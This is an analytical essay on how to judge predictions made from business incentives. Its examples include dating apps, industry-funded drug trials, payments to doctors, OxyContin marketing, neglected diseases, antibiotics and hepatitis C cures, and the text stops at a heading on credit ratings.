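# The Track Record of Predictions Made from Business Incentives

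## What a prediction from incentives claims and how to judge it

An incentive-based prediction forecasts a social outcome from what an organisation gains or loses by acting in a certain way. Economists, journalists, campaigners and company founders all make them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, made a well-known one in 1998 about search engines funded by advertising. Others concern drug companies that fund trials of their own drugs, agencies paid to rate bonds by the borrowers who sell them, social media firms that earn more the longer people scroll and, lately, companies that build AI. "Incentives" here means those of organisations, although AI researchers also use the word for whatever a model's training rewards.

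The first example is the familiar argument that dating apps will keep their users single, and that fewer people will therefore pair off and marry. The reasoning is that an app funded by subscriptions can lose two paying customers each time it creates a lasting couple. In February 2024 CBS News reported a proposed class action in which six plaintiffs accused Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, of using addictive design to lock users "into a perpetual pay-to-play loop", even though Hinge markets itself as "designed to be deleted". The prediction that there will be fewer couples in society at large goes further than this complaint and depends on four premises.

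### The four premises

The payoff premise is the claim that the company gains from the action once all its gains and losses are counted. For dating apps, this is less obvious than it looks. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) found in records from a large dating platform that users with few matches were much more likely to leave by the next month, and that the first few matches did the most to keep them. The paper treats keeping users as the ultimate goal of most such platforms, and it presents a ranking algorithm that directs scarce matches to the people whose staying depends on them most. A company that used it would give extra matches to some of the users with few matches, because keeping them is profitable. However, a "match" in these data means only that two people liked each other's profiles, not that they became a couple, and a user who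 leaves to get married is counted the same as one who leaves dissatisfied. The company may therefore still lose money when matches lead to marriage.

Economic theory gives little support to the obvious version of the prediction, that a matching platform profits by giving users bad matches. *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2025) models a monopoly platform that sells access to different pools of possible partners and cannot see how desirable each user is. The platform earns most by sorting more and less desirable users into separate pools. Spoiling the cheap pool would not push desirable users to pay for the better one, because it means mixing the two kinds of user, which puts more desirable people in the cheap pool and makes it more attractive to the users the platform wants to charge more. Mixing also wastes good pairings. Sorting remains the most profitable choice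 even if the platform can charge users only while they are single, so it gains nothing by prolonging their search with bad introductions. The result requires that desirable people gain most from each other and that less desirable people are willing to accept one another. If the platform can also change how often people meet, it sometimes profits by making less desirable users meet people less often.

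The response premise is the claim that the company will take the action because it is profitable. This claim can be wrong because firms overlook some profitable actions, employees object to others, and a founder may care about something other than profit. There is little public evidence on dating apps. The 2024 lawsuit against Match Group might have produced some, but a federal judge sent the claims to arbitration and the court case then ended, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025).

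The effect premise is the claim that the action will cause the predicted social outcome, at the predicted size. The cleanest test of a causal claim is a randomised experiment, in which a researcher decides by lottery who gets the treatment. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so a later gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the treatment. Researchers can rarely do this to a whole society, so they look for a natural experiment, in which some change sorts people or firms into comparable groups without a researcher assigning them.

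When Tinder launched, it promoted its app on American campuses through fraternities and sororities, so their members took it up faster than other students did. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) compares how the two groups changed, using surveys of about 1.1 million students between 2008 and 2019. After the launch, members had on average 0.22 more sexual partners a year than expected from the change among other students, and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to have had sex at all. The share living with a partner showed no detectable change.

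The researchers also express the increase as 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies from person to person. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Standard deviations let readers compare effects on quantities with different units, such as partners and test scores. An increase of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 53rd percentile. That change is real but would be hard to notice in any one person.

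The evidence on marriage gives the pessimists more support. In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) studied American counties, using app activity 20 to 100 kilometres away to isolate the part of local use that local conditions did not cause. Between 2017 and 2023, 1% more activity on mobile dating apps lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. From 2002 to 2013, when people used desktop websites, more use raised divorces and barely changed marriages. They acknowledge that the method rests on strong assumptions. In *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, Rosenfeld followed couples over time and found that those who met online were no more likely to break up, and that heterosexual couples who met online married sooner, but Rosenfeld does not claim a causal effect.

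So the apps may well have reduced marriages. But Ershov and colleagues attribute the fall to easy searching and uninformative profiles, which lead people to keep looking and to choose badly from photographs. That could happen even if no company withheld good partners. A test of the effect premise would compare an app that withholds good partners with one that doesn't, and none of these researchers had such a pair.

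The counterforce premise is the claim that no law, norm, competitor or customer will stop or offset the action in time. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, did take legal action against Match, but it is debatable whether it acted in time. It sued in 2019, and in September 2025 it announced that the company would pay $14 million, stop misrepresenting its guarantees, stop locking customers out of accounts they had paid for, and make Match.com easier to cancel. These terms cover advertising and billing, but not how the company chooses which users to show each other, which was the predicted source of harm.

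### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a forecaster gives the payoff premise a probability of 0.9, the response premise 0.9 if the payoff is real, the effect premise 0.5 if the company acts, and the counterforce premise 0.6 if the other three hold. The numbers are invented, but none is outlandish, and each step is at least as likely as not. Multiplied together they give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.243

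or about one chance in four. How much the forecast improves when one premise becomes certain depends heavily on which one it is.

| Premise | Probability, given the ones before it | Whole chain if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Response | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Effect | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Counterforce | 0.6 | 0.41 |

A leaked memo showing that a company profits from something and does it for that reason establishes the first two premises but raises the forecast only to 0.30. Certainty about the effect doubles the forecast. People who argue publicly about companies tend to focus on evidence like the memo.

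The probability given to each premise has to assume that the earlier premises came true. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, who lists neglect of this as the first mistake people make with such chains. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* objects that a Trump who had already cleared four of them would probably have had better than even odds at each of the last two. The premises of an incentive argument also depend on one another. If an action earns a company billions, the company can afford lobbyists, and the counterforce is weaker than usual. A large profit can also come with a stronger counterforce, since a large and visible harm tends to prompt legislators to act.

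The number of steps matters too, because eight premises at 0.9 each multiply to 0.43, and people are reluctant to assign 0.99 to anything. Joe Carlsmith lists both problems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he uses such a chain to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that seek power. He adds that the product is a lower bound, because the outcome can happen without every premise being true.

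A predicted outcome can occur even if the incentive chain breaks, so a fall in marriages would not by itself show that the forecast's reasoning was right. Marriages might fall simply because searching is easy, for example. If the chain has a 0.243 probability of holding, and the outcome still has a one in five chance of occurring when it breaks, the outcome's total probability is 0.243 + 0.757 × 0.2, or about 0.39. If the outcome does occur, the probability that it came by the predicted route is 0.243 divided by 0.394, or about 62%.

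### Three things that resemble it

Extending a trend requires no view about who gains. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year, because he thought progress in medicine was exponential. The programmer Dan Luu later checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions for which admirers claimed 86% accuracy, and scored it at 7%. Extending trends has a better reputation in other areas, usually illustrated by computer chips and solar panels, and it is a useful baseline for judging predictions from incentives. If marriages were already falling before the apps arrived, extending that trend would have predicted the decline as well as a theory about subscriptions would.

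Predicting from incentives is different from guessing at motives. An incentive-based prediction is about what is profitable, so it can be right about a dating company even if the staff sincerely want everyone to find love. Someone guessing at motives starts from what they think people secretly want, and often uses that guess to discount what people say. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten reported repeatedly finding this easy to justify but actively misleading for forecasting. That is one person's experience, but the mistake is a familiar one.

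Explaining a scandal by incentives after it has happened earns less credit than predicting it, because the explainer can pick the incentive that fits. This holds on either side of a debate philosophers have had since the nineteenth century, over whether a theory deserves more credit for facts it predicted than for facts it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their claims are now identical, yet most people would trust the second person more about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes thought that timing in itself added nothing,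 and that a hypothesis proposed in advance deserves credit for the independent grounds it usually has.

### Scoring a prediction

Four questions follow. Was the prediction dated and made beforehand? Was it specific? Did a rival prediction exist? And which premise held?

The first condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu describes a Google engineer who said in 2013 that advertisements would come to look like search results through many small changes, each profitable and too minor for colleagues to fight. Luu reports that this is how it happened. The reasoning is excellent because the engineer identified the resistance and explained how the company would get around it, but the forecast is weaker as evidence because Luu published it in 2026, after the outcome.

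In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts to grade and found that many could not be graded. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how reliable. Forecasters also seldom stated their confidence, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence and a fair one for someone who claimed 50%. Some predictions sound specific but contain almost no information. Luu's example is the claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which nearly follows from the fact that the company was spending more than it earned.

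The third question is based on the philosopher Alan Musgrave's view, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a successful prediction counts as novel when the best competing theory does not make it. Without a competing theory, we can't tell whether a correct prediction was difficult to make.

The fourth separates the result from the reasoning, as Luu does. Each premise gets a verdict of held, partly held, failed or untested. For dating apps, the payoff premise partly held, since companies gain by keeping users, though perhaps not by denying them partners. The other three premises are untested, although some good evidence supports the outcome itself, fewer marriages.

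A forecast's direction, size and timing need to be judged separately, because it can be right about one and badly wrong about the others. Incentives mostly help predict direction. They give a reason to expect more of something, but seldom a reason to expect 50% more rather than 5%. Size matters because the choice between ignoring a practice and banning it usually depends on it. Timing matters because a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. Luu notes that futurists with poor records can still claim that some of their predictions came true, but took two to twenty times longer than they had said. Delay also gives opposing forces time to emerge, so a harm that is ten years overdue may never happen.

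### Famous hits and rival incentives

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of selected examples, with defenders listing predictions that seem prescient and critics listing bad misses. This is a serious problem for incentive-based predictions, because a scandal prompts people to look for whoever warned of it, but nothing prompts them to look for warnings that weren't borne out. Luu tried to avoid the problem by taking futurists from Wikipedia's list, and all of them had poor records. To find good predictors for comparison, Luu had to rely on memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the result. In Luu's review, people who applied one or two big ideas to every subject generally did badly whether or not the ideas were correct, and "follow the money" is an idea of this sort.

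Incentives can also support conflicting predictions. A dating company gains by keeping subscribers, which could lead it to withhold partners or to supply matches before subscribers quit in frustration. It also gains from a reputation for weddings, so it might try to produce some. Each prediction cites a real incentive, and together they cover almost anything that could happen. Karl Popper complained that followers of Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could adjust those theories to explain any event. Forecasters can avoid this problem by saying beforehand which incentive will outweigh the others and by what date the effect should show.

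Drug companies, finance, advertising and social media have the fullest records, largely because people already suspected them, which led courts, regulators and academics to investigate. Those records can show which premise of a prediction failed and why. They can't give an unbiased estimate of how often predictions from incentives come true, because the four industries were chosen for their notoriety. That estimate would also require cases from industries where the same reasoning would have led people to expect trouble but none occurred, and few people write about those.

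## Drug companies: sponsored trials, marketing and the choice of medicines

A new drug reaches patients after clinical trials, which compare it with a placebo or an older drug. Industry funds about 70% of trials, according to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The company then promotes the drug to doctors, who choose drugs for their patients but seldom pay for them. Before the trials, the company also decided which diseases were worth working on. Critics have predicted from these facts that trials will favour whoever paid for them, that doctors who accept company money will prescribe badly, and that medicines without a profitable market won't exist.

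Marcia Angell, a physician who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued for the first two. In 2000 she published an essay titled *Is Academic Medicine for Sale?*, and in 2002 she described companies' marketing to doctors as "bribery from the drug companies". She had some evidence to draw on, since researchers had been comparing industry trials with others since the 1980s, but the best causal evidence came long afterwards.

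### Sponsored trials

Comparing company-funded trials with other trials can't show whether the funding changes the result. Companies may fund trials of better drugs or test their drugs against weaker rivals, and Oostrom finds that they do both. Either practice would make sponsored trials more favorable to the company's drug, even if the funder had no effect on the result of a given test. Several trials with different funders often test the same two drugs against each other, so Oostrom avoids the problem by comparing those trials.

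The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent much of the next 15 years testing it against Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Every trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which drug.

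Seventeen trials of one pair of drugs prove little, so Oostrom makes the same comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counts as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial or had ties to an author. In sponsored trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% of patients on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against a placebo is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points.

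Across all the pairs, sponsorship adds 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead over the placebo, or over the least effective drug in trials without a placebo. That is 49% of the average lead, which is 0.35 standard deviations. The number of patients who recover grows by much less than 49%. A sponsored drug is also 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the most effective drug in its trial.

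When companies funded all the trials of a pair of drugs, the effect is 83% of the average lead, compared with 39% for pairs that include trials by academics or government agencies. This is what one would expect from incentives, because a rival company gains if the other drug does worse, while a government agency has no financial stake in the result. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because giving more weight to trials with more patients lowers the estimate from 0.17 to 0.10. For antipsychotics alone, chance could explain the result.

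Sponsors could rig a trial, for example by giving too low a dose of the rival drug or by picking patients who are likely to improve. Oostrom checked each trial's dose, length and size, along with the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. Sponsored trials of a given pair of drugs looked much like the others, and the differences accounted for only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Trial reports also omit details that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

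Sponsored and unsponsored drugs clearly differed in which results reached a journal. When a sponsored drug's lead was one standard deviation larger, its trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs the figure was 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. Suppose a company runs four honest trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, and by chance its drug wins two and loses two. If the company publishes only the wins, every published number will be accurate, but people who read the journals will conclude that its drug is better.

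Oostrom made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of how much of the sponsorship effect missing trials explain. Of 163 antidepressant trials entered in a public registry between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or roughly one in four, had results in the data. The data also included 77 unpublished trials, and Oostrom used copies of these in place of the missing ones. If each unpublished trial in the data represents four trials, the sponsorship effect falls by about half. If every trial in the data, published or not, represents four, it falls by about 90%. Both figures assume that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones in the data.

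If hidden trials are the main problem, a list of every trial begun would reveal it, whereas inspecting published trials for flaws would not. Preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's plan before anyone knows its results, is meant to provide that list. In 2005 a committee of leading medical editors made it a condition of publication in their journals. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations before the requirement and fell by 0.155, or about 70%, afterwards.

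Preregistration may not have caused all of this, because Congress also passed a law in 2007 requiring many trials to report their results, and attitudes to secrecy were changing. Registered trials showed a smaller sponsorship effect than unregistered ones, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker. Registration also doesn't guarantee that results get reported. One estimate that Oostrom cites put compliance with the 2007 law below 50%, and by 2020 regulators had never fined anyone for breaking it. Doctors also still prescribe drugs tested under the old rules, including Prozac, which won approval in 1987.

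Psychiatric trials depend on an observer's rating of a patient's mood or behaviour, which leaves more room for judgement than a blood test, so the result may not carry over to the rest of medicine. The standard reference for medicine as a whole is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Industry studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. They had no more of the standard design flaws and were better at blinding, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) found a similar pattern. The odds that a trial recommended the new drug were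 5.3 times as high if a for-profit organisation had paid for it, and neither the drug's measured benefit nor its side effects seemed to explain the difference.

Newer work makes the average effect look smaller. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), pooled studies that compare trials within the same meta-analysis, a statistical summary of trials on one question. The ratio across 2,725 trials was 0.95, and a ratio below 1 means commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no overall effect. The exaggeration was 12% in studies that considered whether the funder could influence the trial, but there was none in studies that considered only who paid. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*,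 by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project with 4,936 trials. Its preliminary ratio was 0.90, based on about a fifth of its data.

A standard formula converts that 0.90 into about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a third of Oostrom's estimate. Part of the gap may arise because deaths are harder to misjudge than moods. Part may also come from the method, since a study that groups all commercial trials together can't detect two rival companies skewing results in opposite directions, which is where Oostrom finds the largest effect. The direction of the first prediction therefore looks right, at least where the sponsor has some control, but 49% is a poor guide to medicine in general.

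Whether patients suffer depends on how much doctors and regulators believe the published results. Oostrom calculates that without the sponsorship effect, the approval rate for the psychiatric drugs in the data would fall from 77% to 70%, and doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. These estimates assume that doctors and regulators take the results at face value, but there is some evidence that physicians already discount industry-funded trials. Also, a patient who isn't prescribed one drug may get a better one or none at all.

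### Meals, fees and prescriptions

Published trials also give sales representatives something to discuss with doctors, often over a meal. Drug and device companies paid American medical professionals and teaching hospitals a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. About $9.5 billion of this was for research, and $3.92 billion was for general payments, which include consulting fees, speaking fees and meals. Most individual payments are small. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) found that 97% of the payments linked to cancer drugs were for meals and 90% were worth less than $35.

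Doctors who receive more from a company tend to prescribe more of its drugs. This correlation alone is weak evidence that payments change prescribing, because sales representatives seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot. Carey and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies, more than half of which did not account for this. To address the problem, they compared each doctor's prescribing of a cancer drug just before and just after a payment from its maker. Spending on the drug rose by 4% over the following year. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year, which is hard to explain unless the payment or the accompanying sales visit caused it.

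*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, based on heart specialists who prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins. It uses a natural experiment. Some teaching hospitals restrict company meals, so sales representatives have less reason to visit the area. Independent doctors nearby then get fewer meals, although the hospital's rules don't apply to them. The paper compares these doctors with similar ones near more permissive hospitals, and estimates that a relationship involving meals raised prescribing of the promoted statin by 34% for the average doctor.

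The 34% and the 4% measure different things. The statin study compares having a relationship with a company to having none, while the cancer study measures the effect of one more payment to a doctor who may already have had several. The statin figure falls from 34% to 19% when the model accounts for two companies buying meals for the same doctors and taking business from each other.

The effect of meals on prescribing varied among doctors, and Grennan and colleagues could not detect any effect in the least responsive tenth. Companies concentrated on the doctors who were likely to respond, and for most of the others the researchers could not rule out that a meal would bring in nothing. This supports a restricted form of the payoff premise, in which companies gain from paying doctors they select well. Huang, Li and Basu (2025), in *The Role of Physician Altruism in the Physician-Industry Relationship*,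 ran an experiment with 280 physicians that measured how much weight each gave to other people's benefit. The less altruistic doctors received $2,184 more a year from industry on average, and only they prescribed more of a drug after its maker paid them.

The extra prescribing raises drug costs. In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente (2022) first estimated that each dollar a doctor received from drug companies added $30 to the cost of diabetes drugs, and that a ban on gifts would cut that cost by 3% to 4%. The 2024 journal version lowered the $30 to $23.

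Harm to patients' health is harder to establish, and it depends on whether doctors were already prescribing too much or too little of the drug. Carey and colleagues found that the extra spending after doctors received payments brought no detectable improvement in their patients' survival, and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. After a payment, doctors also began treating patients who were already less likely to die. The study doesn't show that the payments caused any deaths. They cite other work that comes closer to showing harm, including a finding that marketing of blood thinners led doctors to give them to patients who should not have had them.

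For statins, the opposite may be true. Full adoption of the 2013 American guidelines would have raised statin use by 24%, so many people who could have benefited weren't taking the drugs. Grennan and colleagues found that meals hurt patients if doctors' ordinary choices already reflected patients' interests, but helped them if doctors were prescribing far too little. Clinical evidence on the value of statins clearly pointed to the second case. The payments therefore left patients better off, though at high expense, since the branded drugs cost around seven times as much as generic ones. Critics who reasoned from doctors' conflict of interest correctly predicted that prescribing would change, but they had less reason to assume that any change would be for the worse.

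Restrictions on this kind of marketing work where hospitals impose them. VICE's *Doctors prescribe cheaper drugs when hospitals limit pharma rep visits* describes a study of more than 2,000 physicians at academic hospitals that adopted such rules in five states between 2006 and 2012. A milder federal law, passed in 2010, made companies disclose their payments, but the record total for 2025 suggests that disclosure has not deterred them.

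### OxyContin

The most serious case under the second prediction concerns opioids. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it heavily to doctors. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Deaths from drug overdoses rose sharply over the same period, but so did the use of other opioids, and later of heroin and illegally made fentanyl, so it isn't obvious how many of those deaths Purdue's marketing caused.

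Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used differences in state prescribing rules as a natural experiment. When OxyContin was launched, five states required doctors to prescribe opioids on triplicate forms so that the state could keep a record. The five were California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use*. Purdue's internal documents, which courts later unsealed, show that the company saw these rules as an obstacle to sales, and it directed less of its marketing to those states. Over the next two decades, OxyContin use per person there was about half that in other states.

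The five states had higher rates of overdose death than the rest before 1996. Shortly after OxyContin's launch this reversed, and their death rates grew more slowly for the next twenty years. According to Penn LDI's summary of the results, *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*, drug overdose deaths in the other states would have been 34% lower in an average year from 1996 to 2017, and opioid overdose deaths 45% lower, if those states had started with the same low exposure to OxyContin as the five.

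Alpert and colleagues also suggest that OxyContin's introduction explains 79% of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, a critique in *Econ Journal Watch*, argues that conceptual and empirical problems leave the evidence "largely uninformative" about the drug's role. The 79% estimate warrants caution because the comparison group has only five states, and anything else that set them apart after 1996 would distort it. For example, illegally made fentanyl spread through eastern drug markets years before western ones, and three of the five states are in the west or south-west. That can't explain a divergence that began in the 1990s, but it could inflate the estimate for later years.

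The study also can't fully separate the effect of the marketing from that of the drug. The forms deterred doctors from prescribing OxyContin and Purdue from promoting it, so the study measures the effect of having less of both. It strongly supports the direction of the second prediction, since Purdue focused its marketing where it expected more profit, and deaths rose more where it sold more. It is weaker evidence of how many of those deaths resulted from marketing to doctors.

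### Diseases without a market

The third prediction is that companies won't develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness, because these mostly affect people who can't pay much for treatment. The World Health Organization and its partners acted on this reasoning as early as 1975, when they began a special programme of research on tropical diseases, partly because companies had so little commercial reason to do the work.

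The forecast that drug companies would neglect diseases of the poor did well. Trouiller and colleagues, in *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases* (2002), counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Pedrique and colleagues, in *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases* (2013), extended the count to 2011 using a somewhat different list of diseases, and found that four of 336 new drugs were for diseases on that list. These diseases account for roughly a tenth of the world's burden of illness, so they received far fewer new drugs than need alone would predict.

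The history of fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, counts against the rival explanation that the diseases are scientifically difficult. The German company Hoechst had worked on the compound and dropped it in the 1980s. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit founded in 2003, revived it and developed it with Sanofi, and European regulators endorsed it in 2018. The molecule had been available for decades, but no one had been willing to pay for the trials.

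Merck's donation of ivermectin is one exception to the response premise. Merck sold the drug for animals, found that it also worked against river blindness in people, and in 1987 promised to give it away for as long as anyone needed it. The company presumably gained some goodwill, and the gift cost less than giving away a drug developed from nothing, because ivermectin was already a profitable veterinary product. Still, a forecaster who looked only at sales to patients would not have predicted a medicine that has since reached many millions of people.

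Plenty of rich patients need antibiotics, but they take them for only a week or two, whereas someone with high blood pressure may take pills for life. To slow the spread of resistance, doctors also hold the newest antibiotics in reserve, which reduces sales. The Infectious Diseases Society of America set out this reasoning in *Bad Bugs, No Drugs* in 2004 and warned that companies were abandoning antibiotic development.

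Several large companies did leave antibiotic development, including AstraZeneca in 2016 and Novartis in 2018. Those that stay can fail even after a drug is approved. American regulators approved plazomicin, an antibiotic from a small company called Achaogen, in June 2018, but the company filed for bankruptcy the following April because hardly anyone was buying the drug.

The forecast was less accurate about the number of new drugs. The United States approved 16 antibiotics in the five years to 1987 and only a handful in the five years to 2012, but approvals then recovered, with four in 2014 alone. Most of the new drugs were variations on existing types. Small companies developed many of them, with help from public money and a 2012 law that gave qualifying antibiotics five more years of protection from competitors. Nobody knows how many lives would have been saved by the antibiotics that were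 never developed. An international team estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, but many of the victims lived in places where even older antibiotics are hard to get.

### Whether companies will sell cures

A more popular version of the third prediction is that companies won't develop or sell cures, because a patient who recovers stops paying. Critics make the same argument about dating apps and marriage. Hepatitis C is a good test. The virus slowly damages the liver, and the older treatments were gruelling and often failed. A company that wanted lifelong customers could in principle have aimed for a drug that controlled the infection without curing it.

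Gilead Sciences agreed in 2011 to pay $11 billion for Pharmasset, a company whose main asset was a potential cure for hepatitis C. American regulators approved the drug, sofosbuvir, in December 2013 under the name Sovaldi. Gilead charged $84,000 for a twelve-week course. In combination with other drugs, sofosbuvir cured more than 90% of patients. Gilead's hepatitis C drugs brought in about $46 billion between 2014 and 2016.

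Some simple arithmetic shows why the payoff premise failed. Suppose a company could sell a lifelong treatment for $10,000 a year, with twelve years left on its patent, and that it values money a year from now at 8% less than money today. The twelve payments are then worth

10,000 × (1 − 1.08⁻¹²) / 0.08 ≈ $75,000

which is less than the price of one course of Sovaldi. The figures for the treatment are invented, but the reasoning is general. A cure can command a high price because it spares the buyer years of other costs, and the company collects the money before a competitor or the end of the patent can take it away. Gilead also had no older hepatitis C treatment to protect. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention that replaces its own product than a newcomer would. For cures to stay off the market, every company able to make one would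 have to hold back, including those with nothing to lose.

In an April 2018 research note on gene therapy, Goldman Sachs analysts asked, "Is curing patients a sustainable business model?" CNBC reported it, and people have since cited it as proof that the industry doesn't want cures. The analysts used the example of Gilead, whose American hepatitis C sales had peaked at $12.5 billion in 2015. They expected less than $4 billion in 2018. Each cured patient left the market and could no longer infect anyone else, so there were fewer new patients as well.

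The point about how long the revenue lasts is sound, but it is far from showing that cures are unprofitable. The note came more than four years after Sovaldi went on sale, so it explained a decline that had already begun. Running out of patients was only one cause. Another was competition from AbbVie, which launched a rival cure in late 2014 and a second in 2017, priced at $26,400 for an eight-week course. The analysts also recommended pursuing cures, in large markets or for conditions where new patients keep appearing, such as the inherited muscle disease spinal muscular atrophy. A year later Novartis won approval for a one-time gene therapy for that disease and priced it at $2.1 million.

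A weaker claim, that some cures make poor businesses, still holds. Pfizer won American approval for a gene therapy for haemophilia B in 2024 and dropped it in 2025, citing weak demand. For hepatitis C, the harm came from the price of the cure, which led many American insurers and state health programmes to limit treatment at first to the sickest patients. In 2023 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that only about a third of Americans with an infection on record since 2013 had cleared the virus. An argument based on the incentive to charge monopoly prices would have predicted this much better than one based on the incentive to keep patients ill.

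### Cancer treatments that take too long to test

Incentives can also push research towards some patients and away from others without anyone intending it. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin trials in people, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. To show that a cancer drug extends life, a trial has to run until enough patients have died. That may take a year or two in advanced cancer, and a decade or more in early cancer or prevention. One would therefore expect companies to prefer drugs for patients who are close to death, even where treating people earlier would save more years of life.

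Budish, Roin and Williams tested this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using records of cancer trials over several decades. There were fewer trials for types and stages of cancer that patients usually survived for longer. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with many thousands in patients whose cancer had come back. Dying patients have the most urgent need and may be readier to try something new, which could explain the pattern. But the pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, as it should be if patents are part of the cause.

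Their best evidence comes from blood cancers. Regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints for these cancers, meaning early signs such as blood counts that stand in for survival. Trials can therefore finish quickly even when patients live for many years, and blood cancers with long survival did not attract less research, as other cancers with long survival did. From this contrast, the researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials had discouraged research. They assumed that shorter trials would have drawn research to other cancers, and that this research would have been as productive as it was for blood cancers. If tumours in solid organs are harder to treat for biological reasons, the true loss is smaller.

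This is a better incentive argument than the one about cures because it specifies which cost deters companies and which patients will lose out. It also implies that the problem should disappear where that cost is absent.

### Verdicts

The third prediction has four rows because its versions had such different results. For the counterforce premise, "partly held" means that opposition arrived late or covered only some cases.

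| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that pay for trials get better results | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Paying and courting doctors changes prescribing and harms patients | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Neglected tropical diseases get few new drugs | Held | Held | Held | Partly held |
| Companies abandon antibiotics | Held | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
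| Companies won't sell cures | Failed | Failed | Untested | Failed |
| Companies neglect cancer treatments that take long to test | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |

The effect premise only partly held for sponsored trials, because the size of the bias varies between fields and nobody has measured the harm to patients. When companies paid doctors, prescribing changed as predicted, but the consequences ranged from a probable benefit with statins to a large, though disputed, share of opioid deaths. The effect premise is untested for cures, because Gilead and its competitors sold their hepatitis C cures, so that case provides no evidence of what would have happened if they had withheld them.

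## Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

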